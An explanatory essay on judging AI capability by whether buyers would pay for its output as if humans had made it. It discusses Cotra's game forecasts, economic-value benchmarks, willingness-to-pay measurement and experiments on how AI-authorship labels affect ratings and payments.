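# Would Someone Pay for It if a Human Had Made It? Purchase Decisions as a Measure of AI Capability

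## What the purchase test asks and the forms it takes

People who track artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe what a system can do by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a way of marking them. Another measure is the purchase test, under which an AI can do a kind of work if a buyer would plausibly pay for the same output from humans. Some forecasts and bets between researchers use this test. It is also the idea behind economic-value benchmarks, which take their tasks from paid work and score AI systems on whether their output is as good as what clients pay people for.

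Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave a clear example in January 2026. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she listed things she was fairly sure AI systems could not yet do but probably would do by the end of the year. One was to make a visual novel, a simple game in which the player reads a story and occasionally chooses how it continues. She put the odds at about 80% that an AI would produce one from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least two hours of play and about the quality of the "trashiest" visual novels on Steam, a large online shop for computer games. She counted only games that still worked and had "at least dozens of people buying them".

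Cotra also made a harder forecast, which she gave about a 20% chance of coming true. Again from one paragraph, the AI had to make either a ten-hour text adventure that she considered as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* or a visual novel that she considered decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. Human developers made both of those games.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored both forecasts as of 13 August 2026, with a good deal of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Both models rated the easier forecast "probably true early", citing visual novels on Steam that their sellers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra wrote that she would bet most of those games took more human iteration than one paragraph of instructions. But she still thought that current models, with good general-purpose software around them, could probably make a game that met her strict wording.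 The models concluded that AI had pretty clearly not yet met the harder forecast.

Cotra therefore bases her "probably" on the Steam listings and her own belief, neither of which is the event she forecast. The listings show that people are selling games made largely with AI, but her post gives no sales figures for them and no account of anyone finishing them. Her belief is about a game that nobody had yet tried to make under her rules.

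### The parts of the criterion

A purchase test has five parts that can be set separately: the product, the buyer, the price, the amount of human help, and the clause "if humans had made it". Cotra's forecast specifies some of these and leaves others open. Setting them differently would have changed the verdict on the same AI systems in the same month.

Cotra's forecast changes from "probably" to "pretty clearly not" when the product changes from two hours of play to ten, and from the worst games that still sell to a particular game she admires. The easier bar is low because a shop with a very large catalogue will contain some bad games that a few people buy anyway, and the AI only has to match those. She also cautioned that she had picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

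The two forecasts also differ in who has to buy. The easier one needs a few dozen strangers among all of Steam's customers, while the only buyer who matters in the harder one is Cotra. A third option is to require a large number of buyers. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had a question of this kind, *By the end of 2025 will there be a mostly AI generated game*, which set the bar at $1 million of revenue. If a visual novel costs $5, sixty buyers bring in $300, which would satisfy Cotra's wording, but $1 million takes 200,000 buyers. An AI could make games that earn $300 all year without making one that earns close to $1 million. A game may also miss the higher figure because it wasn't advertised enough, which has little to do with how well the AI wrote it.

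The purchase test involves both what the buyer pays and what the maker spends. Cotra named no selling price, but she wrote in a footnote that, where it mattered, she imagined the AI having a computing budget comparable to what a human would charge for the same task. A human developer might charge several thousand dollars for two hours of playable story, so an AI could pass on Cotra's terms even if its game earned $300 and cost far more than that to make. The same issue came up when she scored another of her forecasts, on organising a child's birthday party. She marked it unclear, writing that AI agents could perhaps already do it, but only with more trouble and more spending on computation than anyone wants to put into a child's party.

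Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, went further and removed the market from the test altogether. In a December 2024 bet, they listed ten tasks, including writing Pulitzer-calibre books, and wagered on whether AI would manage eight of them by the end of 2027. They suggested a limit of about a million dollars of computation plus ten person-weeks of effort per task. They also told their judges not to fail a task merely because nobody had attempted it, for instance because it lacked commercial potential. By that standard, a visual novel that cost a million dollars to generate and sold few copies would count in the AI's favour if it was good enough.

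Cotra's own doubt was about human help. On the strict reading of the test, a person writes only one paragraph. On a loose reading, the person may also rewrite weak scenes, throw out bad pictures, fix bugs and ask again. The games now on Steam probably pass only on something like the loose reading. Selection is also a form of help, though it is easy to overlook, because someone who generates fifty games and uploads the best has judged which one was worth uploading.

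A scaffold, which Cotra also calls a harness, is the software around a model that lets it use tools, files and applications over many steps. Human engineers write scaffolds, and one built for a single game can supply much of the skill that the test is meant to measure in the model. Cotra therefore allowed only a generic scaffold in her forecast about playing Pokémon.

Other proposals allow different amounts of human help. The software engineer Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, proposed a good novel as a milestone. He ruled out a human editor, even though most human novelists have one, because an editor's work would make the result harder to interpret. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI runs a business while a person approves various steps, opens the bank account and signs contracts. Marcus and Brundage specified "little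 or no human involvement" for their creative tasks and left the details to the judges.

Newman's essay has the best example of why the test needs its clause about human makers. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, aphorisms and poems by a computer program called Racter. Newman calls the book little more than a stunt, because it attracted interest only as the work of a computer and Racter had none of the abilities that writing a book normally takes. If sales alone counted, machines would have passed the test for books four decades ago. Newman therefore doesn't count any theorem, discovery or design that people value only because an AI produced it.

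The same thing can happen with games. A commenter on another prediction-market question, Manifold's *When will AI-rendered video games have 1 million paid users?*, described one early system as not worth paying for "unless you're just curious about the technology". Another commenter had sold their position because they expected a barely working demo to settle the question after a million subscribers had each tried it once.

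Knowing that an AI made something can also put buyers off. In the forum thread *AI rule for Spring Thing*, about the rules for a festival of text games, one participant wrote that a story with an AI-written label meant an "instant skip". The same person said they would be intrigued by a social simulation that used a language model to track its characters' emotions. The label can therefore lower or raise demand, even from the same player, and the condition "if humans had made it" is meant to exclude both effects. Sellers advertise the Steam games as AI-made, so their sales reflect both the buyers who were curious about AI and the customers the label put off, in unknown proportions.

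The clause also keeps AI's effect on the market from distorting the test, though its writers seldom mention this. Newman noticed the problem when he considered measuring AI by the share of open jobs it could do on freelance sites such as Upwork. Once AI can do a kind of job cheaply, clients stop posting it at the old price or stop posting it at all, and the jobs still open are the ones AI cannot do. The measured share stays low however capable the systems become. The same would happen with visual novels. If anyone can get one by writing a paragraph, few people will pay for yet another, and the answer to "would someone buy this today?" will be no because the AI succeeded. Asking what people would have paid for the work in a market supplied by humans avoids this problem. Cotra's wording avoids it only partly, since she compares the AI's game with the worst ones selling on Steam, and by the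 end of 2026 AI may have made some of those.

### Where the idea came from

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an ancestor of the purchase test in a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. He argued that real human-level AI would have to mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He wanted an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* gives his measure of progress, which was the fraction of jobs that machines could perform acceptably. He took his sample of jobs from America's Job Bank, a public list that had grown to more than 1,500 jobs by the time of his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). The list included paralegals, programmers, dishwashers, roofers' helpers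 and marriage counsellors. To colleagues who might find this test too hard, he replied that humans do all of those jobs and asked what else "human-level" could mean.

According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson first required that programs perform the jobs, then relaxed this to showing that people could automate them, partly because many present jobs would vanish anyway, as making buggy whips had. This shifts the question from what employers have done to what they could do, and the phrase "if humans had made it" makes the same shift for buyers in the modern test. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's formulation as a practical goal because they considered human intelligence too varied for anyone to build a fine-grained measure of it.

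OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter than Nilsson's test in requiring systems to outperform people, rather than just do acceptable work, and to do so with little help. The Charter does not specify who would judge the comparison or how. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer statement of principles puts less weight on AGI, but the phrase "economically valuable" is still used, including in the titles and abstracts of benchmark papers.

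In a July 2025 interview (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025), Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" that he liked but had not invented. An employer contracts an agent to do a particular job for one to three months, then decides whether to hire it. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann suggested applying the test to a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. AI would count as transformative once it passed for about half the jobs, weighted by money, though he added that the exact threshold was not important.

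Mann's version improves on the employment test in one respect, because the employer believes for those months that a human is doing the work and does not have to imagine it. It is also much harder than making a game, because three months in a job requires answering colleagues, recovering from mistakes and finding out what the boss wanted. A visual novel is a single product that a customer decides whether to buy, and a system could write games that sell without being able to do any of those things.

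Interest in such criteria grew as older measures became less useful. MIRI suggested in 2013 that one could run Nilsson's test by giving machines a vocational exam for each job. Ten years later GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but Newman argued that it still lacked things legal practice requires, such as memory, sustained reasoning and a reliable grasp of facts. Exams set narrow, well-defined problems, which makes them easy to mark but also lets a system pass using methods that don't work on the job. By mid-2025 Mann was saying that new benchmarks saturated within six to twelve months of release, meaning that top systems reached nearly full marks. In *The Second Half*, an essay on where AI research should go next, the researcher Shunyu Yao argued that evaluation now mattered more than training.

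Economic statistics move too slowly to show what AI can currently do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calls adoption rates and GDP growth "lagging indicators", noting that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after they worked. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that AI had advanced quickly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it was unclear how much of this progress turned into economic value. Asking whether AI output would sell could provide an earlier measure than GDP and a more relevant one than those tests.

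How much more relevant is debatable. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) argues that AI systems suffer a "messiness tax", a loss in performance when they move from well-scoped tasks to real work, where the instructions are vague and success is hard to measure. It suggests that this loss may be a constant factor, in which case progress on tidy tasks would still track progress on messy ones, at a lower level. A purchase test accounts for this loss only to the extent that its tasks are messy, and a complete written brief with all the files attached is already tidier than much paid work.

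### Stand-ins for the buyer

Almost no one who applies a purchase test has an actual customer, so they use a substitute. The choice of substitute affects how much weight a pass deserves.

The easiest substitute for a real purchase is a forecaster's opinion, which takes an afternoon and can cover any product, including ones that don't exist yet. For forecasts too expensive to test directly, Cotra planned to rely on friends who understand current AI well, and in August she delegated much of the scoring to the two models. Marcus and Brundage set more formal terms. Both sides had to agree on the judges, who could consult anyone and take months. But those judges decide whether a task is technically feasible, and don't have to consider whether anyone would pay for the result. A forecaster who says that a game would sell is predicting how other people would spend their money, and doesn't have to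 buy the game. Surveys have a related weakness that economists call hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real.

Several benchmarks use an expert's preference instead. The AI gets a request like one a professional would get, often with supporting files, and has to return a deliverable, meaning the finished file or files a worker would hand over. A human professional has done the same job, and that version is the reference deliverable. In GDPval, people from the relevant occupation rank the two without labels. The AI's win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer its deliverable, and its win-or-tie rate also counts those they judge equal. An AI that wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 50 has a win rate of 35% and a win-or-tie rate of 50%. The win-or-tie rate is arguably the better guide for a purchase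 test, since a customer who sees no difference has no reason to refuse the AI's version.

Removing the labels brings this comparison close to "if humans had made it", at least where the style does not give the AI away. But preferring a deliverable is different from buying it. An expert may prefer one of the two, or call them equal, when no client would accept either, and may mark down an AI's report that a client would gladly buy at a tenth of the price. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval's reference deliverables, notes that such comparisons measure relative quality as judges see it, not absolute quality or money saved, and that the human version may also contain errors.

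A judge can also take the role of the client. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, which consists mostly of past freelance projects, decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's deliverable as the work they had commissioned. This sets a minimum standard, which a preference alone does not. The evaluators judge the deliverable as a whole, whereas many other benchmarks use a rubric, a written list of requirements that are scored separately. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first but found them inadequate, particularly for design work, where a deliverable could meet every requirement and still fall below a professional standard. A rubric for Cotra's visual novel, for example, might require two hours of play, branching choices, no crashes and a coherent ending, but a game could meet all of these requirements and still be so dull that nobody finishes it.

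In a fourth arrangement, each job has a price and a test. If the AI's deliverable passes the test, the price counts toward the AI's total in dollars, so one $1,000 job weighs as much as twenty $50 jobs. The price is what a client offered for human work, but no client looks at what the AI made, so the total's validity depends on whether the test catches what a client would have complained about. This can work well for software that has to return correct results, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a story is worth five dollars.

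The last form of the test is an actual sale. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make a million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate and advertise. Sales to strangers are strong evidence that people will pay, and they avoid hypothetical bias because the money is real. But the takings depend partly on luck, marketing and novelty, which is why Newman rejected commercial success as the measure of his novel. When Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its office, it also looked beyond the takings. It framed its verdict as a hypothetical hiring decision, saying it would not hire the model if it were going into the office vending business.

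## What a hypothetical purchase can reveal in theory

In economics, a buyer's willingness to pay is the highest price at which they would still buy a product. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) point out in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* that a buyer facing exactly that price would be just as content to keep the money. Even a sale for real money shows the seller only that the buyer's willingness to pay was at least the price, and a refusal shows only that it was lower. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay*, give the example of someone who agrees to buy a product for $2 and whose limit could be $2.01 or $20.

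Suppose an AI-made visual novel sells 40 copies at $4 after 100,000 views of its shop page. This shows that someone would pay for it, but only one viewer in 2,500 did. Some of the others might have paid $2, and some probably clicked by accident, but the sales figure can't be used to distinguish between them.

Whether anyone buys a game depends heavily on how many people see it. If only one viewer in 25,000 likes a worse game enough to pay for it, the chance of selling at least one copy is about 4% when 1,000 people see the page and about 98% when 100,000 do. Because the game is the same in both cases, a criterion that requires only one buyer partly measures the size of the audience.

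A usable criterion therefore needs a price, a defined group of potential buyers, and the share of them who must buy. Ajeya Cotra's easier forecast sets neither a price nor a share. It mentions buyers only to describe the Steam games she uses as a standard of quality, and those games may sell to very few of the people who see them. A more precise version would require the AI's game, priced at $4, to sell to at least as large a share of the people who see it as human-made visual novels do at that price. For commissioned work, the equivalent is the share of clients wanting that job done who would accept the AI's work at the going rate.

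### What people say they would pay

Most purchase tests involve no sale, so they are also subject to hypothetical bias, which economists measure as the ratio of stated to actual payment. A ratio of 2 means that people say they would pay twice what they actually pay.

For a long time, researchers usually estimated that the amounts people say they would pay are two or three times what they actually pay, and an early meta-analysis of 29 experimental studies put the average ratio at about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues thought this was misleading. Their paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that had used the same method to get both the stated and the actual amounts. The mean ratio was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. A few extreme results account for most of the gap, since the ten largest ratios averaged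 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

Later work has not settled on one figure. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, with 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at private goods, the kind people buy for themselves, and found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies. The figures differ partly because the older collections also include public goods such as environmental protection, and partly because Schmidt and Bijmolt dropped two outliers and averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme results. Their figure is closer to Murphy and colleagues' median than to the other reported means, and it is probably the best starting point for something like a $5 game.

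The bias also seems to grow with the amount. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, people who say they would pay $10 pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 pay about half of that. Schmidt and Bijmolt found only weak evidence that price itself affects the bias, but clear evidence that the bias is larger for specialty goods, which buyers search hardest for. When researchers asked people directly, the predicted overstatement was 9% for convenience goods and 28% for specialty goods. A commissioned report or design is more like a specialty good. However, the largest average payment in Murphy and colleagues' data was $95.50, so applying these ratios to a job worth several thousand dollars means extrapolating far beyond the data.

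An average ratio can also understate how much a purchase test exaggerates demand when few people would really buy, because even a small rate of mistaken yeses can far outnumber the real buyers. Suppose 1,000 people were asked whether they would buy the visual novel that really sells to 0.04% of viewers. On average, fewer than one of them would actually buy it. If just 1% say yes out of politeness or carelessness, the survey finds ten buyers, about 25 times the true number.

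To reduce the bias, some researchers remind people of their budgets before asking, and others use a "cheap talk" script, which warns people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. In nine studies that reported results with and without such corrections, Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of 2.66 without them and 1.18 with them. Murphy and colleagues were cautious about the causes of the bias, because nobody had a theory of it and their statistical results changed with the choice of model.

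Forecasters must also guess how much other people would pay. *Overestimating Others' Willingness to Pay* (Frederick, 2012) showed that these guesses tend to be too high. In one experiment, marketing students entered private bids for ten products and estimated the median bid for each. Their estimates averaged 40% above the true medians. Rewarding accuracy did not eliminate the bias, so a forecaster with no stake in the outcome is unlikely to do better.

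### Making the answer honest

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a procedure that gives people a reason to state their true limit. Applied to a game, it works as follows.

1. The player states the most they would pay.
2. The researcher draws a price at random, from a range that the player's answer cannot affect.
3. If the price is at or below the stated amount, the player must buy the game, and pays the drawn price rather than the stated one.
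4. If the price is higher, the player cannot buy the game, and there is no haggling.

Players do best by stating their true value, because their answer affects only whether they buy, not how much they pay. Suppose a player values the game at $5. If they say $8 and the drawn price is $7, they have to pay $7 for something worth $5 to them. If they say $3 and the drawn price is $4, they miss a purchase that would have left them $1 better off.

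The same result follows from the expected gain. Suppose every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely. A player who values the game at v and states b will buy with probability b/10 and, when they buy, pay b/2 on average, so the expected gain is (b/10) × (v − b/2). If v is $5, stating $3 gives an expected gain of $1.05, stating $5 gives the maximum of $1.25, and stating $8 gives $0.80.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Much Will People Pay for That?* describes trials of the procedure with a soft drink, a slice of cake and a ballpoint pen, in which shoppers had to spend their own money. *How Should Consumers' Willingness to Pay Be Measured?* compares four methods against real purchases, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure was one of the two that passed the tests.

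The hardest trial was in northern Ghana, where Berry and colleagues offered water filters to people in 15 villages. Bidders first practised on a token item, usually a bar of soap, and the surveyor warned them before the draw that they could not change their bid afterwards. Other villagers were offered a filter at a fixed price of 2, 4 or 6 cedis (a cedi was then worth about 67 US cents), and 92%, 47% and 20% accepted, respectively. At all three prices, the share of bidders who bid at least that much was lower than the share who accepted the fixed price. Berry and colleagues tested whether people were bidding low to bring down future prices, or whether a fixed price was pulling valuations up towards it, and found support for neither explanation. About a fifth of the people who lost the draw either offered to pay more than their bid or wished they had bid more.

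Two ways of asking, both with real money, produced different demand for the same filter. Berry and colleagues did not conclude that the procedure had failed, since the filter was unfamiliar and many bidders had trouble with numbers. They also note that the proof that honest bidding is best assumes people weigh risks as standard theory says they do. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "what people would pay" as a fixed quantity that a good enough method will uncover.

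A researcher could run the procedure on AI work fairly easily. Players would try the first half hour of a game, with no author named, and then state the most they would pay. The researcher could then calculate what share would pay $4, and a second group could do the same for a human-made game. But like every method that uses real payments, the procedure requires the game to exist, so it can't help forecast the value of a game that nobody has tried to make. It also addresses only the problem that the payment is imaginary, and leaves open whether the buyer should imagine a human author.

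### What the clause about human makers holds fixed

The clause "if humans had made it" keeps feelings about AI authorship out of the test. Researchers can study those feelings separately by changing only the stated author. The clause also holds the price at its level before AI made the product abundant, which can make a large difference.

What a buyer will pay for one product depends on what else they could buy. Take a player who would get $8 worth of enjoyment from a visual novel and wants only one. If an equally good human-made game costs $5, the player will pay at most $5 for the AI's game. If anyone can generate an equally good game for 10 cents, the most the player will pay falls to 10 cents, although the AI's game is just as enjoyable. Competition between sellers also pushes the price down towards the cost of producing one more game.

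With the clause, the tester compares the AI's game with the $5 alternative, so the result depends on quality. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but it makes the dollar figures a poor guide to earnings. Ten thousand such games are worth $50,000 at the old price and $1,000 at the new one. The clause also needs to specify a date, because once human developers use AI for most of their work, games made by humans alone will have no current price, and the tester will have to use an old price or estimate one.

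A less obvious drawback of the clause is that a buyer who imagines a human author will also tend to imagine the other things a client gets when commissioning work from a professional. These include some assurance about where the contents came from, a person who answers for mistakes, and usually the right to send the work back for changes.

These extras have their own price. The American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Measure Willingness to Pay Is Flawed* (2023) describes how sellers can decide how much warranty to offer by treating the warranty as one attribute of the product. Suppose a company would pay a law firm $3,000 to review a lease, but only $800 for the same pages from a source that takes no responsibility for them. If an AI produced those pages, a purchase test on the pages alone would value its work at $3,000, although the company would pay only $800 for what the AI supplied.

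Liability seems to be a matter for firms and contracts, so a measure of what AI can do should exclude it. A company could insure the AI lease reviews it sells without making the model any more capable. Revisions are also part of accountability, but they are harder to exclude, because understanding a client's vague complaint and fixing the right thing is a skill, and often a large part of the job. Provenance can matter even more. A building surveyor's report is valuable because somebody inspected the roof. An AI could write a report with the same wording and format without any inspection, and a buyer who assumed a human had written it would pay the full fee for a document with no evidence behind it.

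### When the buyer cannot check the work

The surveyor's client might never find out. Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives an example of each kind. Buyers already know what they are getting with petrol, can inspect clothes before paying, and learn about a wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even afterwards. Its typical example was repair work, and much legal and medical advice is a credence good too.

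*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* explains why experience does not help customers recognise bad work. If a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A patient who loses a healthy appendix also feels fine. Bad outcomes are hard to interpret too, since a wisdom tooth can start to hurt soon after a competent check-up. Customers in such a market may keep paying for bad work indefinitely. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled a competitive market in which customers lack the expertise to assess the service before or after buying it, and proved that this market has no equilibrium without fraud.

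A sale is stronger evidence of competence when competent work sells much more often than incompetent work. Suppose an observer thinks an AI's work is 50% likely to be competent. If 60% of customers would buy competent work and 5% would buy incompetent work, one sale raises that probability to about 92%. These rates might fit a chart or a logo, where flaws are visible. For a legal opinion, perhaps 60% would buy a competent one and 55% a fluent but wrong one, because both look the same to a client even if the AI intends no fraud. A sale then raises the probability to only about 52%.

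In human markets, clients partly deal with this by relying on licences, reputations and the threat of a lawsuit. Buyers who are asked to judge an AI's work as "if humans had made it" may extend that trust to the AI, especially in markets where they mostly rely on trust instead of checking the work themselves. For these kinds of work, it makes more sense to have another professional examine the result, though the test then measures an expert's opinion instead of a client's willingness to pay.

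### The case for trusting buyers

The best argument for the purchase test is that buyers weigh everything that matters to them, while no rubric covers all of it. Someone deciding whether to spend $4 on a game considers the writing, art, bugs and jokes together, along with things they could not have listed beforehand. The Remote Labor Index abandoned rubrics for a similar reason. Buyers are also harder to fool because they have no set list of criteria to optimise for.

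This is a good argument, but it applies to buyers who have seen the product. A forecaster asked whether a future game would sell has no game to judge and will probably rely on a few features that come to mind, which amounts to using an unwritten rubric. Even a real customer on a shop page is judging screenshots and a description. A visual novel is more like wine than clothes, because nobody knows whether it is dull until they have played it, so the 40 sales may reflect the cover art more than the story.

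Buyers' choices also depend on factors unrelated to how well the maker did the job. A customer may skip a good game because they bought another one yesterday, or choose it because it was at the top of the page. The American Marketing Association stresses that willingness to pay depends on context and on what the buyer compares the product with. Buyers have little reason to consider harm to others, so a game assembled from another artist's drawings may sell as well as an original one.

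The argument therefore works best for products that people can try in full and judge for themselves, with their own money at stake. For a visual novel, a good test would be whether players who finish one of the AI's games, without knowing who made it, buy the next one at full price.

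## Experiments that change only the stated author

To measure how much the stated author matters, researchers give people the same story, picture or song and tell some of them that a person made it and others that an AI did. People usually rate the work lower when they think an AI made it. The few experiments in which people also spend money have found no clear difference in what they pay.

### How much the label lowers ratings

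*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest series of these experiments. In most of the 16 online studies, people read a short poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers said the author was either an AI or a person, usually "a participant in a prior study". The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business reports a total of 27,000 participants and an average drop in ratings of 6.2% when the work was labeled as AI-written.

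Raj and colleagues varied the narrator, the characters and what readers had just learned about AI's abilities, but nothing they tried reliably removed the penalty for AI authorship. Poor writing can't explain it, because readers in both groups saw the same text. The penalty also appeared when the researchers told readers that an AI had written stories that were in fact prize-winning work by humans.

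*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments. Labeling a work as AI-made had a small negative effect on how people perceived and liked it, and a moderate negative effect on how much meaning they found in it. The results varied so much between studies that De Rooij doubted the bias was a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

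*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a broader meta-analysis of 440 results, most of them about AI products and services other than art, from 76,142 people. It found that people responded to AI less favourably by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual answers spread. The gap was 0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. It was 0.16 when people's answers had real consequences for them and 0.22 when they did not, but that difference could easily be chance. The data therefore don't show that real stakes remove the penalty.

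### When people have to pay

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Such answers are subject to hypothetical bias, so experiments with real money are a better guide to what people would pay.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown. All 654 participants, who were US residents, read a short biography of Brown. Half then read the story believing he had written it, while the other half learned that it "was written by Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT)". The story broke off in the middle, and participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. A random draw set the price, as in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

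The AI label lowered the story's quality score by 0.28 standard deviations, but the average payment, about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups. Both groups were also willing to spend nearly the same amount of time typing out text in exchange for the ending. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the label lowered the quality score by half a standard deviation but did not significantly change their offers.

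This is good evidence against a large price penalty, but the study could have missed a small one. Across all readers, those who scored the story's quality one standard deviation higher paid 4.8 cents more on average. At that rate, the lower scores under the AI label would reduce payment by about 1.3 cents, which is less than the margin of error of roughly 2 cents either way implied by the published statistics. Abel and Johnson also point out that their readers were already halfway through the story. Someone who skips anything with an AI label, like the participant in the Spring Thing thread, would never get that far.

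The experiment closest to Ajeya Cotra's forecast used computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 296 amateurs and 180 people with creative jobs design simple games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. They could play each version before asking for changes. For the AI's own games, a language model sent the same agent one message, with no testing or revision. The researchers used one standard prompt for all of these games and did not select the best results.

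The amateurs later acted as buyers, along with 549 people who had designed nothing. Each buyer stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on. Some buyers saw no label, while others learned that a game's designer was "another participant who worked with an AI" or "an AI on its own". Buyers who saw no label offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the humans' games, and those who saw labels offered 6.0 cents more.

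The change of 0.8 cents is well within chance, but the uncertainty is about 6 cents in either direction, so the label could have cost the AI's games several cents without the experiment detecting it. A bigger limitation is that an AI wrote the code for every game, and buyers could see this on the labels. A buyer who dislikes all AI-made art had little reason to prefer one label to the other. The result concerns whether buyers value human ideas and direction, and it may not apply to a game that a person wrote and drew by hand.

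Authorship may matter more when people decide what to pay a worker. *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025) reports that people reduce compensation for workers who use AI. The people setting the pay may be judging how much the worker's effort deserves, a question that does not come up when a player buys a finished game.

Auctions could provide more evidence about objects people take home. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) registered a laboratory auction of human and AI images that viewers cannot tell apart. A follow-up of the same title by Heinrich et al. (2026) adds mugs with poems on them and varies whether bidders learn who made the picture or poem.

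### Separating the quality gap from the label gap

When people compare an AI's work with a human's and know which is which, their choice reflects both a quality gap and a label gap. The quality gap is the difference they would see if both works had the same label. The label gap is the difference the label makes to a single work. To measure both, researchers have to show some people false labels.

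Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran such an experiment with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a new version of each from a plain account of the story and a brief instruction. They edited the output only to remove phrases like "Here is the rewritten version".

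A total of 556 people then chose which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. No money depended on their choices. With no authors named, they chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. With the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", they chose it 47.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, the figure rose to 61.5%. The human passage got the remaining choices in each case, which gives all four combinations of author and label:

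| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 61.5% | 47.8% |
| Human wrote it | 52.2% | 38.5% |

The quality gap is the AI passage's 9.3-point lead within either column, where the label is the same. The label gap is the 13.7 points that the human label adds within either row, where the text is the same. When both passages are labeled correctly, the human passage leads slightly, 52.2% to 47.8%, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

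The purchase test corresponds to the top left cell, where the AI did the work and the buyer believes a human did. But the 61.5% in that cell overstates the AI's performance, because the competing passage was labelled as AI. A fair test would label both passages as human. Haverals and Martin did not run that comparison, but the 9.3-point gap within the left column is an estimate of its result. The unlabelled comparison gives a similar gap of 10.6 points.

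Some of the label gap may come from Queneau's reputation, because the human label named a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only on AI judges. A purchase test is ambiguous in the same way unless buyers know which humans to imagine as the makers. A player may pay more for a visual novel by a famous studio than for the same game by an unknown developer.

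Swapping the labels moved the choices of the 13 language models used as judges by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as it moved people's. If the two newer models that helped Cotra score her forecasts share this bias, they may have judged the AI-made games on Steam too harshly.

The actual author can affect ratings more than the stated author does. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people rated written advice, again with both true and false labels. AI advice scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than human advice, while advice labelled as human scored 0.26 higher than advice labelled as AI. On those numbers, correctly labelled AI advice would still score higher than correctly labelled human advice.

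### Blind comparisons of creative work

Leaving out the author's name is simpler than giving a false one, but people may still guess whether the author is human. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred an AI's calm track thought a human had composed it. They may have liked it partly for that reason, or assumed that a track they liked must have been composed by a human.

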